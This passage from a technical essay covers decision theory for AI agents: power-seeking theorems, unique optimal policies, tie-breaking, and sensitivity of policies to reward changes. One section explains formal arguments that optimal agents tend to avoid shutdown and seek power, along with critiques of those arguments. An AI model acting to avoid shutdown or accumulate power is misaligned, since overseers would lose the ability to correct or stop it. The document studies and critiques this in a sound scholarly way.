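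Grace accepts that coherence arguments don't rule out any behaviour, but holds that they may still make some behaviour less likely. This seems plausible for an agent that already has goals but pursues them inconsistently. If an agent wants money but keeps paying to go round in circles, it could become coherent by coming to value the circles. But by its present standards it would do better to stop paying, which would make it more goal-directed. Her argument is about how agents are likely to change, so it is compatible with Shah's logical point. It is weaker for an agent that never had goals about the world.

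### Actions that are best for most utility functions

Every corner of a polytope has a cone, but the cones can differ greatly in size. If we draw the utilities of A, B and C independently from the same bell curve, Hedge is best about 3.7% of the time, and Risky and Safe about 48% each. If we instead fix A at 1 and C at 0 and draw b uniformly between them, Hedge is best 20% of the time. Most of the difference arises because only one in six of the independent draws ranks A first and C last. Whether an action is best for "most" utility functions therefore depends on the distribution we draw them from.

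*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2021) defines "most reward functions" without choosing a particular distribution over them. An orbit is the set of all reward functions obtained by reassigning the rewards of one reward function among the states. An action is optimal for most reward functions in this sense if, in every orbit, at least as many reward functions favour the action as favour the alternative.

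Suppose an agent can go left and shut down for good, or go right and then choose a kitchen or a garden to stay in. It cares only about its average reward in the long run, so rewards along the way don't matter. There are six ways to assign three different rewards, such as 5, 3 and 1, to shutdown, the kitchen and the garden. Going left is best in the two that give 5 to shutdown, and going right is best in the other four.

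The proof matches each reward function that favours left with one that favours right. If a reward function makes left strictly better, swapping its rewards for shutdown and the garden gives the garden the highest reward, so right becomes better. Swapping again restores the original, so two different reward functions that favour left can't turn into the same one that favours right. At least as many reward functions must therefore favour right as favour left. Here, swapping shutdown with the kitchen matches each reward function that favours left with a second one that favours right, hence the ratio of two to one.

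The general argument requires the options on the right to contain a copy of those on the left, meaning that swapping certain pairs of states turns every pattern of visits available on the left into one available on the right. The agent doesn't have to stay in one place at the end. Turner and colleagues prove two main versions of the argument for actions.

The first result applies at every discount factor to an agent that must go left or right at a fork. If the right side contains a copy of the left, and the agent can reach the states on each side only by choosing that side at the fork, then going right is optimal for most reward functions. If the right side also offers an extra option that is strictly best for some reward function, the same is not true of going left. Few environments have the symmetry this result requires, because the copy must match the left side step by step.

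The second concerns long-run average reward, so it compares only the states or cycles in which the agent can end up. One set of these must contain a copy of the other, and neither set may share states with any remaining cycle that could be the strict best. These conditions are much easier to satisfy. One consequence of the second is that, for most reward functions, the best policy doesn't end in a given state, such as shutdown, if the agent could stay forever in at least two others. In Pac-Man, with its usual score removed, moving straight into a ghost leaves the player in a single "game over" state, while other moves keep thousands of endings available. Most reward functions on states therefore favour staying alive, even though few of them resemble the real score.

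Turner and colleagues connect this with power, which they define as the ability to achieve a range of goals. The power of a state s is

(1 − γ)/γ × the average, over reward functions, of [optimal value of s − R(s)].

The definition of power subtracts R(s) because the agent has no control over where it starts, and the factor in front puts the result on the scale of a single reward. If the rewards are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1, a state that the agent can never leave has a power of 1/2. A state from which the agent can choose either of two states to stay in forever has a power of 2/3, which is the average value of the larger of two such rewards.

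An action that leads to a state with more power isn't always more likely to be optimal, because power depends on the average value of the best option available from a state, not on how often the action leading there is optimal. In one example, an action leads to a state with three possible long-run destinations, while the alternative leads to a state with only two of the three. The first state has a power of 3/4 and the second 2/3, but the first action is optimal for only a third of reward functions, because it is a detour unless the extra destination is the best of the three.

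The argument also works only if utility depends on states. Suppose utility can instead depend on the full sequence of actions, including actions that have no effect after shutdown. If the agent chooses left or right at each of two steps, there are four sequences, and two begin with left. When we permute the utilities of the sequences, each sequence is best equally often, so left and right are equally often the optimal first action, even if left shuts the agent down.

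### Objections to the power-seeking results

Counting permutations gives every reassignment of rewards the same weight, but designers don't assign rewards at random. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that some members of an orbit may be much more likely than others and that designers usually try to specify a good reward function. They reply that it may still be hard to specify one that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking. That may be true, but the theorem doesn't show it, because a majority within each orbit tells us little about a designer's choice unless we also know how the designer picks from the orbit.

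The result about shutdown applies equally to any other single state in which the agent could remain. For example, under most reward functions a robot's best policy is not to stay forever at the exact centre of a room, but this doesn't show that the robot is averse to being there. Shutdown differs because the agent can't leave it, so the agent can avoid staying there only by never entering it.

In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow examines Nick Bostrom's thesis that agents with very different final goals would all have reason to preserve themselves and their desires, improve themselves and acquire resources. Gallow imagines an agent with randomly selected desires and finds that its choices are biased towards leaving less to chance, preserving its desires and keeping more choices open for later. He finds no bias towards the other items on Bostrom's list, and concludes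 that the biases he did find give at best weak support to the claim that superintelligent machines would probably cause a catastrophe.

A small example shows how the bias against chance arises. Suppose an agent can have A for certain, B for certain, or a coin toss between C and D, and its four utilities are independent random numbers between 0 and 1. The coin toss is best in 7/24 of cases, or about 29%, rather than the third it would be if all three options were equally likely to be best. Its expected utility is the average of two utilities, which is less likely to be very high than a single utility. This bias is far from enough to predict what a particular agent will do.

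David Thorstad argues in *What Power-Seeking Theorems Do Not Show* that theorems of this kind don't establish that artificial agents are likely to seek power in a way that would disempower humanity. Turner and colleagues concede that they don't yet understand formally when an agent that seeks power in their sense takes it away from others. Their proofs cover only optimal policies in finite environments that the agent can fully observe, whereas learned policies are rarely optimal and most real tasks are only partly observable. They expect the main conclusions to carry over, but state that their results don't prove that superintelligent AI would seek power.

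In *Will Artificial Agents Pursue Power by Default?*, Christian Tarsney thinks there is some truth in the claim that power is useful for a wide range of goals. But he thinks the claim may not help much with prediction, because we often can't say which of two options gives more power without knowing what the agent wants. The formal definition of power has the same problem, since shutdown has the greatest power of any state if we average over reward functions that reward only shutdown. Tarsney thinks the claim is more predictive for agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power. An option that leads to almost complete control offers nearly everything the other options do, so we can rank it above them without knowing much about the agent's goals.

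## When the best policy is unique

Two policies tie for best when the utility function lies on the border between the region where one is optimal and the region where the other is. With finitely many policies, almost no utility functions lie on a border, but people often write down ones that do.

### Why ties are exceptional

Hedge and Safe have the same expected utility only if

0.3u(A) − 0.5u(B) + 0.2u(C) = 0.

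In the three-dimensional space of utility functions, the solutions form a plane through the origin. A plane has no volume, so if we draw the three utilities independently from bell curves, the probability that the resulting utility function lies on the plane is zero.

Turner and colleagues prove this for any number of outcomes. Two different outcome distributions x and y tie only when (x − y) · u = 0, where the dot means multiplying matching coordinates and adding the results. Since x − y isn't zero, the utility functions that satisfy this equation form a hyperplane, a flat set with one dimension fewer than the whole space, which has measure zero (no volume). Ten distributions make 45 pairs and so at most 45 hyperplanes, which together still have no volume. Almost every utility function therefore has a single best distribution.

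The same argument works for visit frequencies in a Markov decision process, because there are finitely many deterministic policies. There are infinitely many randomised policies, but their visit frequencies are mixtures of the deterministic ones, so none can beat a strictly best deterministic policy. For long-run average reward, *Logarithmic Regret of Exploration in Average Reward Markov Decision Processes* (2025) proves that adding smooth random noise to the rewards leaves one best action in each state with probability 1, provided the agent can get from any state to any other. *Towards Blackwell Optimality* (2025) gives a quick test of whether the optimal policy in such problems is unique. We find one policy that takes a highest-valued action in every state, then check that it settles into the same set of states wherever it starts and that every alternative action is strictly worse. A policy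 that passes remains the only optimal one after any small enough change to the problem.

We can also fix the rewards and vary the environment. *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (Harwood, Faustino and Altair, 2026) allows any fixed rewards on states, as long as the rewards aren't all equal, and draws the transition probabilities uniformly at random. With probability 1, exactly one deterministic policy is then optimal. This holds for discounted reward and for long-run average reward.

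Harwood and colleagues treat the difference in value between two policies as a function of the transition probabilities. This function is analytic, so it is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of measure zero. One environment in which the two policies differ in value is therefore enough to show that they differ for almost all transition probabilities. To construct one for discounted reward, they pick a state where the policies act differently and let the first policy's action there lead straight to the state with the highest reward. Every other action, in every state, leads to a state chosen uniformly at random, so the first policy does better.

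They also show that each policy is the only optimal one in an equal share of environments, because swapping the effects of two actions turns an environment where one policy is optimal into one where another is. With five states and two actions there are 32 policies, each optimal in 1/32 of environments. Varying the utility function instead of the environment can give very unequal shares, as with Hedge's thin wedge.

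### Mixtures and situations never reached

When b is 0.4, Risky and Hedge both have an expected utility of 0.5, and so does every random mixture of them. So if two policies tie for best and the agent can randomise, infinitely many policies tie for best.

If an agent randomises and might pick a policy that is worse than the best, its expected utility is lower than the best policy's. Randomising is therefore optimal only among policies that tie for best. This matters in games, where players sometimes have to randomise.

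A single best outcome distribution doesn't guarantee a single best policy. A policy specifies what to do in every situation, including those that never arise under it. A walker's policy specifies which way she would turn after leaving by the back door, even if she always leaves by the front. Two policies that differ only in situations that never arise under either have the same outcome distribution, so they have the same expected utility under every utility function. The hyperplane argument doesn't apply to them because x − y is zero.

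If the agent acts for only one step and some states have no chance of being the starting state, policies that differ only in those states always tie. Harwood and colleagues therefore need an extra condition for the one-step case. They don't need it for two or more steps, because in almost all of their random environments every action has some chance of leading to every state.

For many purposes, the optimal policy need not be unique, as long as all optimal policies produce the same distribution of outcomes. *A Fully Problem-Dependent Regret Lower Bound for Finite-Horizon MDPs* (2021) studies agents that learn by repeating a task. If all optimal policies visit the states with the same probabilities, then any learning method that performs well on every such task eventually visits each state about as often as an optimal policy would. This does not determine what the learner would do in states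 that optimal policies never visit, which matters if a mistake or another person might put it there.

A stricter definition of optimality removes this kind of tie. Turner and colleagues count a policy as optimal only if it does as well as possible from every state, so the walker's policy must also be best when she starts at the back door. Even then, a tie remains if two actions have exactly the same effects, such as pressing either of two buttons that call the same lift.

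### Strict concavity

The best policy can also be unique when the agent chooses an amount. Suppose someone divides 12 hours between two projects, and x hours on either project are worth √x to her. Spending 2 hours on the first and 10 on the second is worth √2 + √10 ≈ 4.58, and swapping the two amounts gives the same total. Spending 6 hours on each is worth 2√6 ≈ 4.90, more than any other division.

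This objective is strictly concave, which means its value at any point between two different options is greater than the corresponding weighted average of their values. The set of options is also convex, so if two divisions of her time are available, every division between them is too. These conditions rule out a tie for best. If two different options both had the highest value M, the option halfway between them would be available and worth more than M, which is a contradiction.

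Both conditions matter. If she has 13 hours and must work in whole hours, a 6/7 split ties with a 7/6 split because she can't divide the hours evenly. If an hour is worth the same however many she has already spent, the objective is linear and every division ties. Expected utility is linear in probabilities, so a random mix of two policies is never the only optimum.

Risk aversion is a common source of strict concavity. If an investor's utility curve bends downward everywhere, her expected utility is a strictly concave function of the amount she puts into a risky asset, so no two amounts can tie for best. Unlike the hyperplane argument, which allows exceptions of measure zero, this argument holds without exception, even when the problem is perfectly symmetric. The two projects are interchangeable, so the only best plan treats them equally.

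### Why people's utility functions produce ties

The argument that ties for best have probability zero assumes that we draw utilities from a continuous range, such as all the numbers between 0 and 1 for b. People tend to choose round numbers instead. If b must be one of the eleven values 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1, two of them (0.4 and 0.6) produce a tie.

Rewarding an agent only for reaching a goal produces many more ties between policies. Suppose an agent starts in the bottom left square of a three-by-three grid and moves one square at a time. Its only reward is 1 for entering the top right square, where the task ends. The discount factor is 0.9. The six shortest routes each take four steps, two to the right and two up in some order, and each is worth 0.9³ = 0.729. Any other route takes at least six steps and is worth at most 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.590.

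So six routes tie for best. If a policy must be optimal from every starting square, 16 deterministic policies qualify, because right and up are equally good in four squares. A ten-by-ten grid has 48,620 shortest routes. Without discounting, every route that eventually reaches the goal is equally good, including one that wanders for a thousand steps first.

These ties depend on the regularity of the grid as well as on the rewards. Going right then up leads to the same square in the same time as going up then right. If moves out of the middle square sometimes fail, the four routes through it become worse and only the two around the edge still tie. In the random environments of Harwood and colleagues, differences like this occur everywhere, so even a reward for a single state almost always has a unique best policy. But designers usually work with regular environments, such as grids, game boards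 and warehouses.

A utility function that ignores the route can also ignore things that people care about. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* describes a hypothetical robot that kicks a credit card under a fridge while crossing a room, because nobody thought to penalise this. If the robot's utility depends only on when it reaches the other side, kicking the card has the same utility as leaving it alone whenever both take equally long.

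Treating outcomes symmetrically can also make more than one policy optimal. In an example from Batra (2026), *From Optimal Actions to World Models*, an agent moves between two states, and in either state, action b is more likely than action a to lead to the second state. If one state has even a slightly higher reward, the only optimal action is the one more likely to lead there. Both actions are optimal only when the rewards are equal, which is what a designer would specify if she didn't mind which state the agent was in.

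Every policy is optimal when all rewards are equal, but this also holds for some very unequal rewards. Batra proves that every action is optimal in every state exactly when the reward for each action in state s equals v(s) minus γ times the expected v of the next state, where v can be any function of the state. Applying potential-based shaping to a reward of zero, with −v as the potential, and averaging over the next state gives these same rewards.

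For example, suppose again that an agent can stay in its room or change rooms at each step, with γ = 0.9, and let v be 10 for room X and 0 for room Y. Staying in X earns 1, moving from X to Y earns 10, staying in Y earns 0, and moving from Y to X earns −9. Every policy has a total value of 10 when the agent starts in X, even though moving to Y earns more at the first step than staying. Staying forever earns 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10, moving to Y for good earns 10 at once, and going back and forth earns (10 − 0.9 × 9)/(1 − 0.81) = 10.

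### Breaking a tie

A tiny change in the rewards can make any one of the tied deterministic policies the only best one. Batra's proof takes a deterministic policy π that is optimal from every state and adds a bonus ε > 0 whenever the agent takes the action that π prescribes. Following π now earns ε more at every step, so the value of each state under π rises by

ε + γε + γ²ε + … = ε/(1 − γ).

Taking a different action once and then returning to π misses the first bonus, so the value of doing this rises by only γε/(1 − γ), which is ε less than the rise from following π throughout. Alternatives that used to tie with π are now worse by ε, and the gap for those that were already worse has grown by ε.

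If both rooms have the same reward, for instance, every policy is optimal. A bonus of 0.001 for changing rooms makes constant switching the only optimal policy, while the same bonus for staying put makes staying put the only one. Either bonus changes the total utility of any history by at most 0.01. The agent's behaviour is completely different under the two bonuses, but it loses nothing by its original utilities in either case.

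The bonus has to depend on the action, because rewards that depend only on the room cannot make constant switching the only optimal policy. A policy that randomises between actions with different effects cannot be the only optimal policy under any bonus, because it is optimal only if the policies it mixes are also optimal.

When an agent's rewards leave several actions tied for best, it needs a rule for choosing among them. A program might take the first of the tied actions on its list. In the grid, this sends the agent along the bottom and then up if "right" is listed before "up", and up the side and then across if "up" is listed first. Other programs keep the current action or choose at random.

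Even an agent that chooses at random can do so in different ways. If it picks one of the six shortest routes at random, each has a probability of 1/6. If it tosses a coin in each square where right and up are equally good, each of the two routes around the edge has a probability of 1/4, because it depends on two tosses, and each of the four routes through the middle has a probability of 1/8, because it depends on three. A softmax agent that chose only between right and up would produce the second set of probabilities, because it takes equally good actions equally often.

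Another kind of rule uses a second utility function. Suppose the middle square is muddy, and the agent avoids mud whenever this doesn't delay its arrival. With finitely many policies, a small enough penalty for mud leads to the same choices. The shortest routes are worth about 0.139 more than the next best, so a total penalty below that affects only the choice among the shortest routes, while a larger one could justify a detour. But an agent that gives arriving absolute priority over avoiding mud violates the continuity axiom, because it wouldn't accept any chance of failing to arrive, however small, to avoid mud.

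The utility function doesn't determine what an agent does at a tie, so someone who knows the agent's utilities and beliefs exactly still can't predict its choice there without knowing its tie-breaking rule. The choice also isn't enough to infer a preference, because an agent that always goes right first may only be taking whichever option is listed first. A better test is to add a small reward for going up first. An indifferent agent will switch for any reward, however small, while an agent that prefers to go right will still go right if the reward is small enough.

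Refusing doesn't always show a preference, though. Someone torn between two careers may prefer neither, but an extra $10 a year for one wouldn't settle the matter. She isn't indifferent between them, so they don't tie. Because her preferences violate completeness, no single utility function represents them.

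## How the choice can jump while its value changes gradually

When b rises past 0.4 in the example of Risky, Hedge and Safe, the agent switches from Risky to Hedge, and its chance of getting B jumps from 0 to 0.5. Its expected utility doesn't jump, because both policies are worth 0.5 when b is 0.4. Expected utility doesn't jump at any other border between optimality regions either.

### Berge's maximum theorem

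The mathematician Claude Berge proved a general version of this in 1959. Suppose an agent with utility function u chooses a policy π from a set Π, and write EU(π, u) for the policy's expected utility. The best attainable value and the optimal set are

V(u) = max EU(π, u), over all π in Π;

Π*(u) = the set of all π in Π with EU(π, u) = V(u).

The theorem assumes that EU(π, u) changes continuously with π and u, and that Π is compact. A finite list of policies is compact, and so is the set of all random mixtures of them. It follows that V(u) is continuous, and that Π*(u) is never empty and is upper hemicontinuous. (The theorem also covers a set of options that changes continuously, such as what a shopper can afford as prices change.)

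Upper hemicontinuity here means that if utility functions u₁, u₂, u₃, … converge to u, each policy πₙ is optimal for uₙ, and these policies converge to a policy π, then π is optimal for u. A policy that is clearly worse than the best one at u therefore can't become optimal after an arbitrarily small change in utility. However, such a change can make some optimal policies suboptimal, so the optimal set need not be lower hemicontinuous.

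| b | Optimal set | Best attainable value |
|---|---|---|
| 0.39 | Risky | 0.500 |
| 0.40 | Risky, Hedge and their mixtures | 0.500 |
| 0.41 | Hedge | 0.505 |

At b = 0.4, Risky and Hedge are both optimal. Raising b even slightly removes Risky from the optimal set, and lowering it even slightly removes Hedge. Neither change adds Safe, which is worth only 0.4 at that point and doesn't become optimal until b reaches 0.6. Hedge joins the set when b rises from 0.39 to 0.40, but it was already worth 0.495 at 0.39, 0.005 less than Risky.

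If no outcome's utility changes by more than e, then no policy's expected utility changes by more than e, because expected utility is an average of the outcomes' utilities. The highest expected utility therefore can't rise or fall by more than e.

Each jump in behaviour appears as a kink in V. As b rises, V stays flat until b = 0.4, then rises with slope 0.5 until b = 0.6 and with slope 1 after that. These slopes are the probabilities of B under Risky, Hedge and Safe. They never decrease as b rises, because V is the highest of several straight lines, one for each policy. In general, if we raise one outcome's utility and leave the others alone, the agent never switches to a policy that makes that outcome less likely.

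With finitely many policies, then, behaviour needs to change only at the borders between regions. In *Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning via Function Encoders*, Ingebrand, Zhang and Topcu (2024) describe a similar pattern in more complex problems, such as simulated robots that must handle many related tasks. They observe that, in practice, a small change in the rewards usually changes the optimal policy slightly, with abrupt changes in a few places, though they accept that someone could construct exceptions.

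### The Policy Cliff

*The Policy Cliff* (Xu, 2025), a preprint, applies Berge's theorem to Markov decision processes to try to explain why language models trained by reinforcement learning can change their behaviour abruptly when their rewards change slightly. It traces how a change in the rewards affects the values of actions, then the set of best actions, and finally the policy.

Suppose no reward changes by more than e, and let D be the largest resulting change in any action's optimal value. The immediate reward changes by at most e, and the discounted value of the next state by at most γD. So D ≤ e + γD, which gives

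D ≤ e/(1 − γ).

Action values therefore change continuously with the rewards. By Berge's theorem, the set of best actions in each state is upper hemicontinuous, which means that a small enough change in the rewards can remove actions from the set but can't add any that are far from all those already in it. If every state has only one best action for the original rewards and for all rewards close enough to them, the set can't lose a member without becoming empty, so the optimal policy is continuous too.

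With finitely many actions, this kind of continuity means that a small enough change of utility doesn't change the policy at all, since the policy can't move gradually from one action to another. A language model chooses from a finite vocabulary, so when the best action is unique, a small enough adjustment to its rewards would leave the optimal text exactly as it was. Xu suggests instead that small adjustments in this case lead to minor changes in the text.

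Xu also proves that any rule for choosing one of the best actions must jump at a tie between finitely many of them. Suppose actions a₁ and a₂ tie for best in some state and the agent takes a₁. Batra broke ties like this with a small bonus for following the preferred policy. To make a₂ the only best action, Xu instead works backwards from the action values. The proof raises the value of a₂ in that state by a small amount ε, leaves the values of the other tied actions alone, and finds the rewards that would produce these values. If Q(s, a) is the value we want action a to have in state s, the required reward is

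R(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γ × expected value of [the highest Q in the next state].

This is the Bellman equation, the standard equation for optimal action values, solved for the reward. The new rewards differ from the old ones by at most (1 + γ)ε, which we can make as small as we like.

Take the agent that can stay in its room or change rooms at each step, with γ = 0.9 and all rewards equal to 0. Every action then has a value of 0. Suppose the agent always stays. We raise the value of leaving room X to 0.001 and keep the other three action values at 0, so that leaving is the only best action in that room.

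| Action | Desired value | Required reward |
|---|---|---|
| Leave X for Y | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Stay in X | 0 | −0.0009 |
| Leave Y for X | 0 | −0.0009 |
| Stay in Y | 0 | 0 |

Being in X is now worth 0.001. This would raise the value of every action that leads to X by 0.0009, but the negative rewards cancel the increase. The agent must now leave X, and this would still be true if we replaced 0.001 with any smaller positive number.

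Choosing at random among the tied actions doesn't prevent the jump. If the agent chooses each of m tied actions with probability 1/m, the same change of rewards makes it choose one of them with probability 1. The probability of that action rises by (m − 1)/m, which is 0.5 for two actions and 0.9 for ten. (Xu also proves that the jumps disappear if the agent gets a reward for randomness itself.)

The proofs are sound, but they explain less about language models than Xu claims. They concern exactly optimal policies and exact ties, and trained models are rarely optimal. Xu argues that ties are common because many phrases can be equally good continuations of a text. This is plausible if the reward depends only on whether the final answer is correct, much like the reward for reaching the goal in the grid. But a learned reward model will rarely give two texts exactly the same score. In a near tie,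 unlike an exact one, a change of rewards has no effect on the best choice until it is large enough to close the gap.

### How large a change it takes

Suppose an agent makes a single decision, and we change each outcome's utility by at most e. The best policy's expected utility falls by at most e, and any other policy's rises by at most e. The best policy therefore stays best if its expected utility was originally more than 2e above that of every other policy.

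Over many steps, a change of e in every reward changes a policy's total by at most e + γe + γ²e + … = e/(1 − γ). The best policy is then safe if the gap is greater than

2e/(1 − γ).

With e = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, this threshold is 2, or 200 times the change in each reward.

We can apply the same threshold to each state. *A Statistical Analysis of Polyak-Ruppert Averaged Q-learning* (2021) defines the gap as the smallest difference, over all states, between the values of the best action and any other. If the optimal policy is unique, this gap is positive, and errors in the action values smaller than half the gap don't change which actions look best. Since a change of e in the rewards moves action values by at most e/(1 − γ), the threshold for the gap is again 2e/(1 − γ). A larger change may still leave most of the policy unchanged. As *A Convergence Framework for Deep V-Learning* (2026) points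 out, errors can change the agent's choice only in states where the values of the best action and some other action differ by at most twice the error.

These thresholds are safe but often far too cautious. They allow for every outcome of the best policy getting worse while every outcome of the other policy gets better. But if both policies can lead to the same outcome, its utility can't go up and down at once.

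To find the exact answer, let p(o) and q(o) be the probabilities of outcome o under the best policy and under a rival. The best policy's advantage is the sum of (p(o) − q(o)) × u(o) over all outcomes. A change of at most e in each utility reduces this sum the most if it lowers the utilities of outcomes that are more likely under the best policy and raises those of outcomes that are more likely under the rival. The advantage then falls by e × Σ|p(o) − q(o)|. The two policies tie when

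e = (difference in expected utility) / Σ|p(o) − q(o)|.

The flip distance is the smallest of these numbers over all rivals. The absolute differences in probability between two policies add up to at most 2, so the flip distance is at least half the gap. The sum is exactly 2 only if the two policies have no possible outcomes in common.

When b is 0.5, Hedge beats both of its rivals by 0.05. Its probabilities of A, B and C differ from those of Risky by 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, and from those of Safe by 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2. Both sets of differences add up to 1, so the flip distance is 0.05/1 = 0.05, twice the guarantee of 0.025. As a check, raising the utilities of A and C by 0.05 and lowering that of B by 0.05 makes Risky and Hedge both worth 0.55.

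| b | Best policy | Gap | Guarantee (half the gap) | Flip distance | Flip distance if only b changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | Risky | 0.10 | 0.050 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| 0.50 | Hedge | 0.05 | 0.025 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| 0.58 | Hedge | 0.01 | 0.005 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| 0.80 | Safe | 0.10 | 0.050 | 0.10 | 0.20 |

The last column is larger because fixing the utilities of A and C at 1 and 0 rules out the most damaging changes. So how robust a choice is depends on which changes we allow.

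The closest rival in expected utility isn't always the one the agent will switch to first. Suppose we add a fourth policy that gives A, B and C with probabilities 0.29, 0.5 and 0.21. At b = 0.5 it is worth 0.54, so the gap between Hedge and its closest rival shrinks to 0.01. But the new policy is so similar to Hedge that the two tie only if A is no better than C, which takes a change of 0.5. Risky and Safe have lower expected utility than the new policy, but a change of 0.05 is enough for either to tie with Hedge.

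In a Markov decision process, visit frequencies replace the probabilities, and the flip distance can be much larger than the guarantee. Suppose an agent's first action earns either 1 or 0 and doesn't affect anything afterwards, and the agent never returns to its starting state. The two options differ by 1 in total value. Their visit frequencies differ only at the first step, by a total of 2, so the smallest change that makes the agent indifferent is 0.5 in each of the two rewards. With γ = 0.99, the general threshold only guarantees that the choice stays the same for changes below 0.005, because it allows for reward differences at every step.

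### What a jump costs

The argument for the gap condition also limits regret. Let u be the true utility function, and let v differ from it by at most e at every outcome. If π is the best policy under u and ρ is the best under v, then

EU(π, u) ≤ EU(π, v) + e ≤ EU(ρ, v) + e ≤ EU(ρ, u) + 2e.

The outer steps hold because switching between u and v changes a policy's expected utility by at most e. The middle step holds because ρ is the best policy under v. An agent that follows ρ instead of π therefore loses at most 2e of expected utility under u, however different the two policies are. Over many time steps with discount factor γ, it loses at most 2e/(1 − γ).

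For example, if b is 0.58 but the agent acts as if it were 0.62, the bound on regret is 0.08 and the actual regret is 0.01. We can tighten the bound to 0.04 by replacing the 2 with Σ|p(o) − q(o)|, which is 1 for Hedge and Safe.

The gap condition follows from the regret bound. Any policy that isn't optimal has regret of at least the gap, so a policy with less regret than that must be optimal. *Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction* (2026) uses this reasoning and notes that the agent still gets the best value but may switch to another policy that ties for best. It also notes that we have to measure the gap on a finite list of policies. If we include mixtures, suboptimal policies can come arbitrarily close to the best value. For example, at b = 0.5, following Hedge 99% of the time and Safe 1% of the time has regret of only 0.0005.

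The bound of 2e/(1 − γ) can't be improved in general. Suppose an agent chooses a room to stay in forever, and one room gives a reward of 0.51 per step while the other gives 0.49. With γ = 0.99, the discounted totals are 51 and 49. Lowering the better reward and raising the worse one by 0.01 makes them equal, and any further change in the same direction makes the agent choose the worse room, a loss of 2 under the original rewards. This loss is 200 times the change in each reward, but only about 4% of the total, or 0.02 per step.

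An agent with the right rewards but inaccurate state values can lose more. *Fast Convergence of Policy Regret in Learning Stochastic Optimal Control* (2026) proves that a single choice based on inaccurate action values loses at most twice the error. But the agent can make such a mistake at every step. *On the Sample Complexity of Discounted Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (2026) shows that if the estimated state values are off by less than ε, always choosing the action that looks best loses at most 2γε/(1 − γ).

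With γ = 0.99, an error of 0.01 in every reward can shift state values by 1. With ε = 1, the bound for inaccurate values allows a loss of 198, which is more than the agent could lose if all rewards lie between 0 and 1. The loss is actually at most 2, because values calculated correctly from slightly wrong rewards are consistent with each other and can't mislead the agent in a new way at every step.

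A jump caused by a uniformly small change therefore has little effect on the agent's expected utility, but it may matter much more to others. When b passes 0.6, switching from Hedge to Safe leaves the agent's expected utility almost unchanged, but the chance of A falls from 0.3 to 0, which would be a large loss for someone who cared only about getting A. The bound also requires the change to be small at every outcome, so it doesn't cover a utility function that is accurate on average but badly wrong in a few cases.

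### Searching for the least change that matters

Decision analysts usually estimate utilities by asking people questions. The answers are imprecise, so analysts want to know how wrong the estimates could be before their recommendation changes. *Sensitivity analysis in statistical decision theory* (Insua, Martin and colleagues, 1997) proposes three steps for finding this out. The analyst discards options that are definitely bad, identifies those that might be as good as the current choice, and finds the smallest change in the inputs that would alter the ranking.

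Suppose an analyst estimates b at 0.5 but thinks it could be anywhere from 0.45 to 0.65. Hedge is worth at least 0.525 over this range, so she can discard Risky, which is worth 0.5. She can't discard Safe, because it is best when b is above 0.6. Her best choice changes only if b is more than 0.1 above her estimate, so she should ask more questions to find out whether b is below 0.6.

Probabilities are uncertain too. Ruggeri, Martín and Ríos Insua (2003), in *Optimal alternative robustness in Bayesian Decision Theory*, measure changes of utility by uniform distance and changes of probability by total variation, the largest change in the probability of any event. They look for changes that would reverse a preference, and for the direction of change to which the preference is most sensitive. If only utilities can change, this direction lowers the utility of outcomes that are more likely under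 the current choice and raises the utility of those that are more likely under its rival, as in the calculation of the flip distance.

Testing utilities and probabilities separately can miss a change in the best option that occurs when both vary together. Martín, Insua and Ruggeri (2003), in *Joint Sensitivity in Bayesian Decision Theory*, observe that most research on robustness had concentrated on the probabilities, although changing both together can have a large effect. In the running example, Hedge is worth 0.55 and Safe 0.50 when b = 0.5. If b rises to 0.54, Hedge is still better, at 0.57 against 0.54. If b stays at 0.5 but Hedge's chance of A is 0.26 instead of 0.3, with C correspondingly more likely, Hedge is still better, at 0.51 against 0.50. If both changes occur, Safe is better, at 0.54 against 0.53.

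The same thing can happen with two uncertain rewards. *Sensitivity Analysis in Markov Decision Processes with Uncertain Reward Parameters* (Tan and Hartman, 2011) analyses a shop that sells an item for $150. The shop can store three items, and in each period customers want 0, 1 or 2 with equal probability. The manager estimates that each order costs $40 regardless of its size, and that owing a customer an item costs $100, but she is unsure of both figures. If her estimates are right, she should restock to three items whenever she has one or fewer.

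The closest alternative to the optimal policy is to order nothing when one item is left. Doing this once would reduce the shop's total expected profit of $858.50 by $0.85, which is the optimal policy's advantage. Each 1% rise in the ordering cost reduces this advantage by about $0.196, and each 1% fall in the penalty for owing an item reduces it by $0.30. The policy therefore stays optimal if the ordering cost alone rises by up to about 4%, or if the penalty alone falls by up to about 3%. If both estimates may be wrong at once, the policy is certain to stay optimal only if each is accurate to within 0.85/(0.196 + 0.30), or about 1.7%. As with the flip distance, the calculation divides the policy's advantage over each alternative by the sum of that advantage's sensitivities, then takes the smallest result.

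These tolerances depend heavily on the direction of the error. The ordering cost could fall by 46% without changing the best policy. Tan and Hartman also consider errors that vary from period to period. This allows more combinations of errors, so the tolerance can't be higher than for constant errors and is sometimes lower.

### Choosing rewards well inside a region

Someone who chooses an agent's rewards can keep them away from the borders where the optimal policy changes. *Robust Reward Design for Markov Decision Processes* (Wu, Ma and colleagues, 2024) studies a leader who adds rewards to certain states, within a budget, to influence a follower. One application is computer security, where a defender adds fake targets to a network to lure an attacker away from real ones.

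In one of their examples, the follower can go to a goal worth 3 or to one worth 2. The leader can place a reward in a state on the way to the second goal, and she gains 1 if the follower passes through that state. With a budget of exactly 1, she can at most make the two routes tie at 3, so her payoff depends on how the follower breaks the tie. With a budget of 1.5, she can make the second route worth 3.5, and the follower will take it even if he values the added reward at only 1.1 instead of 1.5.

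Wu and colleagues recommend choosing an allocation as far as possible from the border of its optimality region. The allocation's margin is the amount of change it can withstand, which is 0.5 in the example with a budget of 1.5. They measure change as the sum of the absolute changes in all the states where the leader can place rewards, rather than the largest single change. With ten such states, an allocation with a margin of 0.5 is safe if the error in each state is below 0.05. They find the allocation with the largest margin by mixed-integer linear programming, a standard method for problems that combine continuous quantities with yes-or-no choices.

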